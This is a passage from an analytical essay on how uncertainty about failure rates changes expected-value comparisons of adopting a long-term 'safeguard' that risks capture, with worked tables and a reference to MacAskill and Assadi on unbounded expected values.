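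### When nobody knows the failure rates

Every figure for capture and brittle failure in these calculations is a guess, and replacing several guesses with their average gives the wrong answer over long periods.

Suppose someone thinks a safeguard has a constant total risk of failure, equally likely to be 0.1%, 1.6% or 10% per century.

| Risk of failure per century | Chance of lasting 100 centuries | Average length of future |
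|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 1,000 centuries |
| 1.6% | 20% | 63 centuries |
| 10% | 0.003% | 10 centuries |
| Unknown, each equally likely | 37% | 358 centuries |
| 3.9%, the average of the three | 2% | 26 centuries |

Averaging the possible risks before calculating the expected length of the future underestimates that length by a factor of about fourteen. The hopeful case is only one of three possibilities, but it contributes 93% of the expected length. Long-run survival therefore depends mostly on how likely the safeguard is to be extremely reliable, and hardly at all on whether the risk in the bad case is 10% or 20%.

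The same reasoning applies to the world without a safeguard. Someone who is 90% confident that the baseline risk is one in six, and sees a 10% chance that it is 0.1%, should value that world at about 105 centuries, although the most likely case is worth only 6. The safeguard with a known 1% capture risk would be worth adopting if the baseline were certain to be one in six, but under this uncertainty it is worth adopting only if the captured future would be worth at least 16 good centuries.

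Uncertainty about the safeguard can reverse the comparison again, in its favour. If every failure leaves a future worth nothing, a safeguard with a total risk of 1.6% per century gives an expected 63 centuries. But if there is more than about a 5% chance that its capture and brittle-failure risks are zero, leaving only the residual 0.1%, the expected figure rises above the 105 centuries without the safeguard. The comparison can therefore depend on two small probabilities, that the world is naturally very safe and that the safeguard is nearly perfect, and hardly anyone has good evidence about either.

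Unlikely bad cases can matter just as much. If a captured regime had a 1% chance of lasting ten million years, with each century as bad as a good century is good, that possibility alone would give capture an average value of about −1,000. This is far below the limit of −93, so the safeguard would not be worth having even against a baseline risk of one in six.

MacAskill and Assadi meet a similar difficulty when they compare theories of how good the best futures could be. Each more extreme theory they consider raises the stakes by more than it loses in plausibility, so the most extreme theory always dominates and the expected value is not finite. The same could happen to a calculation that allows captured futures of any length. Limiting how long a regime might last, or how much a distant century counts, avoids the problem, but whether the safeguard was worth having would then depend heavily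 on the limit chosen.
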